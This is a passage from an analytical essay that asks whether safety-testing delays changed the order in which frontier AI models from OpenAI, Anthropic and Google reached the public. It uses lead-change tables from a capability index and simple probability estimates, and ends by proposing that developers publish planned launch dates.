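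The delay let Alibaba launch first. Alibaba released two versions of its downloadable model Qwen3-235B on 25 July, according to Epoch AI's dates. One scored 139.0, slightly below gpt-oss, and the other scored 144.8. Without the delay, OpenAI would have launched gpt-oss 7 to 11 days before them, but it launched 11 days after. This is one of the firmer results because Altman had publicly named the planned launch week.

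Even if OpenAI had released gpt-oss in mid-July, it probably wouldn't have been the best downloadable model, because the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 had already scored 142.0.

Given the timing, OpenAI may also have delayed the launch partly to improve its model after seeing Kimi K2. But Altman mentioned only safety, and a tenth of a point is a small gain for three weeks' work if OpenAI was trying to pull ahead of Kimi K2.

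### Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 50 partners on 7 April 2026, 16 days before OpenAI released GPT-5.5. If that restricted release counts as a launch, Anthropic was first, and withholding the model from the public did not change the order. OpenAI reached the public first, however, because Anthropic did not offer a model of this class publicly until it released Fable 5 on 9 June, 47 days after GPT-5.5.

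It is not known when Anthropic had enough chips for a general release. If it had them before 23 April, which seems more likely than not, GPT-5.5 launched first because Anthropic held its model back out of caution.

It is also uncertain how the two models compare, because Mythos Preview has no ECI score. The closest substitute is Fable 5, which runs on an updated version of Mythos Preview. Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro, the strongest version of GPT-5.5, have such close scores that their order has changed over time. ProPakistani reported that Fable 5 had taken first place by 161 points to 160. GPT-5.5 Pro was ahead by 0.3 points in the data behind the GPT-4 comparison, which Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced in July, and by September Fable 5 led again by 0.8. Epoch refits the index as it adds models and benchmarks, so old scores shift slightly.

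On 7 April the highest score was GPT-5.4 Pro's 158.6. If Mythos Preview was better than GPT-5.4 Pro but worse than GPT-5.5 Pro, the hold kept Anthropic out of first place for 16 days. If Mythos Preview was already as good as Fable 5 in the September data, the hold kept Anthropic out of first place for all 63 days until June.

### Launches on the same day, and two days apart

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on Thursday 5 February 2026. Because both launched on the same day, a testing delay of even one day at either company could have decided the order. UK AISI had three working days to test Opus 4.6. If Anthropic was waiting only for that testing, it could have launched on Monday 2 February, before OpenAI.

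OpenAI could make the same argument, since it also tested its model before release. If testing delayed both companies by three days, it didn't change their order. Outsiders don't know when either model was otherwise ready, so they can't tell whether testing changed the order in this case. The shared date may not be a coincidence, because a company that hears of a rival's launch can move its own launch forward.

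It isn't clear whether Opus 4.6 would have taken the overall lead by coming out first. It beats the previous record, set by GPT-5.2 Pro, by 0.8 points in the July edition of the index but falls 0.1 points short of it in the September edition.

The launches of September 2026 were almost as close. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September, and OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, starting with selected organisations. Anthropic was first even if a restricted release counts as a launch. Without its safety work, OpenAI would have been first if that work delayed Astra by three days or more, which is very likely given the two-week pause in training and the repairs that followed.

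Two things make this change of order less significant. Fable 5.1 updated a model that customers had been able to use since June, so Anthropic's two-day lead can't have mattered much. Anthropic also knew from OpenAI's warning of 7 August that Astra was coming, and might have launched Fable 5.1 earlier if OpenAI had launched Astra earlier.

Fable 5.1 may have launched before Astra because Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, Fable's restricted counterpart, without waiting for UK AISI. If the institute had needed another three working days, as it did with Opus 4.6, and Anthropic had held both versions until then, Fable 5.1 would have come out on Friday 4 September, one day after Astra.

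### GPT-5.6 and GPT-6.1 Astra

GPT-5.6 is the only model in the table for which outsiders know the exact day it could have shipped. Altman had planned an open launch for 26 June 2026, but the government's request postponed it to 9 July. Two rivals launched in between, Claude Sonnet 5 on 30 June and xAI's Grok 4.5 on 8 July. Neither was close to GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of OpenAI's three versions, which scored 161.1 against 155.9 for Sonnet 5 and 153.9 for Grok 4.5. But Sonnet 5 nearly matched Luna, the weakest version, which scored 156.2. So if OpenAI had planned to launch all three versions together, the delay let a comparable rival launch before Luna but not before Sol.

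GPT-6.1 Astra is the best candidate for a hold that let rivals launch first. OpenAI had planned to release it in October 2026 but still hadn't done so on 30 November. Anthropic opened Fable 5.2 to all users on 9 November, according to Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026), so GPT-6.1 Astra would have launched first if OpenAI had kept to its plan. OpenAI's next Astra, version 6.2, must also have launched after Fable 5.2, because OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* compares the two models.

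Google's case is harder to judge. Financial Express' *Google launches Gemini 4 Argon with focus on coding, robotics and enterprise* (2026) quotes Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announcing the general release of Gemini 4 Argon on 13 October. The hold put Argon ahead only if OpenAI had meant to launch between 1 and 13 October. It is also uncertain whether Argon was comparable to GPT-6.1 Astra. Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Argon is now available in the Gemini app* reports that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis gives Argon the same score as GPT-6 Astra, but GPT-6.1 Astra was presumably better than its predecessor.

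Google had also delayed its own model. According to Free Press Journal's *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders*, only vetted security specialists could use Argon at first, while Google took part in the government's voluntary review and improved its safeguards. This restricted period lasted about two weeks. GPT-6.1 Astra, the rival most likely to overtake Argon in that time, was also on hold. When several companies delay at the same time, the delays partly offset each other and the launch order may stay the same.

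### Nine changes of lead in 27 months

Individual launches show what happened to a few well-known models. Counting how often one company takes the lead from another is a rougher way to judge the risk.

The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead on the index changed hands 17 times after February 2024. That figure counts models, so it includes cases where a company beat its own model and kept the lead. In Epoch AI's data of September 2026, 17 models set a new record after GPT-4. Eight of them were OpenAI models replacing another OpenAI model, and the other nine moved the lead from one company to another.

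| Date | New leader | Company | Margin in ECI points | Days since the previous change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 February 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic | 0.3 | – |
| 9 April 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | OpenAI | 1.1 | 40 |
| 20 June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 1.2 | 72 |
| 12 September 2024 | o1-mini | OpenAI | 6.6 | 84 |
| 31 March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 2.0 | 200 |
| 16 April 2025 | o3 | OpenAI | 2.4 | 16 |
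| 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 2.8 | 216 |
| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 2.0 | 23 |
| 9 June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 0.8 | 180 |

The count is less reliable than it looks, because Epoch treats any increase, however small, as a new lead. The July edition has only eight changes, because Fable 5 scores just below GPT-5.5 Pro there. It would have ten if Opus 4.6 came out a few hours before GPT-5.3-Codex and led until that release. In another edition, which Epoch AI used to compare downloadable and closed models, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro narrowly passes GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, and OpenAI retakes the lead two weeks later. Adding those two changes to the table would give 11.

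### The chance of losing the lead during a delay

Nine changes in the 831 days from the first to the last make one change about every 92 days. If changes arrived at random at that steady rate, the chance of at least one during a delay of t days would be

1 − e^(−9t/831)

where e is about 2.718. For a short delay this is close to t divided by 92. For a longer one it is somewhat less, because two changes can fall within the same delay.

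| Assumption | One week | 30 days | Six weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 changes in 831 days | 7% | 28% | 37% |
| 11 changes in 831 days | 9% | 33% | 43% |
| 9 changes in 1,267 days | 5% | 19% | 26% |

The third row covers the period from GPT-4's launch to 1 September 2026. This is arguably fairer, because a period that begins and ends with a change of lead makes changes look more frequent than they are. But the third row's period includes GPT-4's long lead, which no company has come close to repeating.

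These percentages illustrate the general risk and are not suited to predicting a particular launch. They are based on the assumptions that changes of lead occur at a constant rate and independently of one another, and that a company's decision to delay doesn't affect its rivals.

The second assumption is wrong, because changes in the lead come in clusters, with quiet periods of half a year or more in between. Google took the lead twice, and OpenAI took it back after 16 days the first time and 23 the second. Storyboard18's *OpenAI fast-tracks GPT-5.2 launch after internal 'code red'* reports that Altman paused less important projects in December 2025 to speed up work on the company's models in response to Gemini 3. The table therefore understates the risk of delaying a model just after a rival's big launch and overstates the risk of delaying one during a quiet period.

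A month of testing also seems to have been much riskier for Anthropic than for OpenAI. A delayed Anthropic model could lose its place whenever another company set a record, even if that company was already in the lead. For example, OpenAI set three records in a row between February and April 2026, none of which counts as a change of lead. Of the 17 records, OpenAI set 12, Anthropic three and Google two, so Anthropic's rivals set 14 and OpenAI's set five. By the same formula, the chance that a rival sets a record within 30 days is about 40% for Anthropic and 17% for OpenAI. Both figures probably slightly overstate the chance of being overtaken, because a rival's record doesn't always match the delayed model.

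### What 30 days are worth in capability

A delay can also be measured by how much progress others make in the meantime. Epoch AI finds that the highest score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models came out. At that rate, it rises by about 0.3 points in a week, 1.2 in 30 days and 1.6 in six weeks.

Models without this kind of reasoning improved by only 6 points a year, so 30 days of testing when GPT-4 came out set a developer back about half a point in relative capability. A month of testing now sets a developer back more than twice as much.

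A difference of 1.2 points is larger than the margin in three of the nine changes of lead and about equal to it in a fourth, but it is smaller than the uncertainty in a single model's score. Fable 5's score of 162.5, for example, could be anything from 159 to 166. Customers who choose a model for one kind of work, such as coding or law, would hardly notice such a difference in a general index. Downloadable models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January 2026, so a 30-day delay uses up about a quarter of the closed models' lead.

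Converting a 30-day delay into 1.2 points gives an average, but record scores rise in jumps. The delayed model itself doesn't get worse. During most 30-day delays, no rival would set a record and the company would keep its position, but during a few, a rival would erase its whole lead at once. If every developer waited the same 30 days, none would fall behind the others.

### Why there is no statistical finding yet

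One of the seven cases in the first table has no answer. The order seems to have changed in four of the other six, if launch means general release and only the strongest version of GPT-5.6 counts. Even if all six verdicts are right and the cases are a fair sample, the usual 95% confidence interval for the true share of cases in which the order changed runs from 22% to 96%.

The six launches in the table aren't a fair sample either. They are well known partly because a rival came out at about the same time or because the company announced a hold. A launch that testing delayed by four days in a quiet month would attract no attention and wouldn't be in the table. The share for all delayed launches is therefore probably lower than four in six, but it's impossible to say how much lower.

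These conclusions are also uncertain. Counting restricted releases as launches reverses the conclusion about Mythos Preview, and a stricter definition of "comparable" could remove the one about gpt-oss. Three of the four changes in launch order rest on a guess about when a model would have launched, or on the assumption that a company would have kept to its plan.

Estimating the share to within ten percentage points would require roughly 100 launches with known dates. About seven or eight record-setting models have appeared each year, so collecting that many would take about 13 years. Including other major launches would be quicker, but the order matters less for most of those.

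Data on more launches would help only if developers published the missing dates. The most important is the planned launch date, which developers would have to record before the final tests begin so that they couldn't later pick one that makes the delay look long or short. The next most important are the day the product was ready apart from safety work and the day the last safety work ended, with separate dates for tests, repairs and official waiting periods. Developers would also have to date the restricted and general releases, and publish all these dates for launches that went smoothly as well as for those they delayed.

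Companies can fairly object to publishing launch plans in advance, since rivals could use them. They could instead give the dates to an outside auditor in advance and publish them six months after the launch, when the dates would have little commercial value.

We would need dates from both Anthropic and OpenAI to answer the question about 5 February 2026, and from both companies involved in any case where a rival may have reacted. If Anthropic brought Fable 5.1 forward after hearing about Astra, only a record of its earlier plan would show it.
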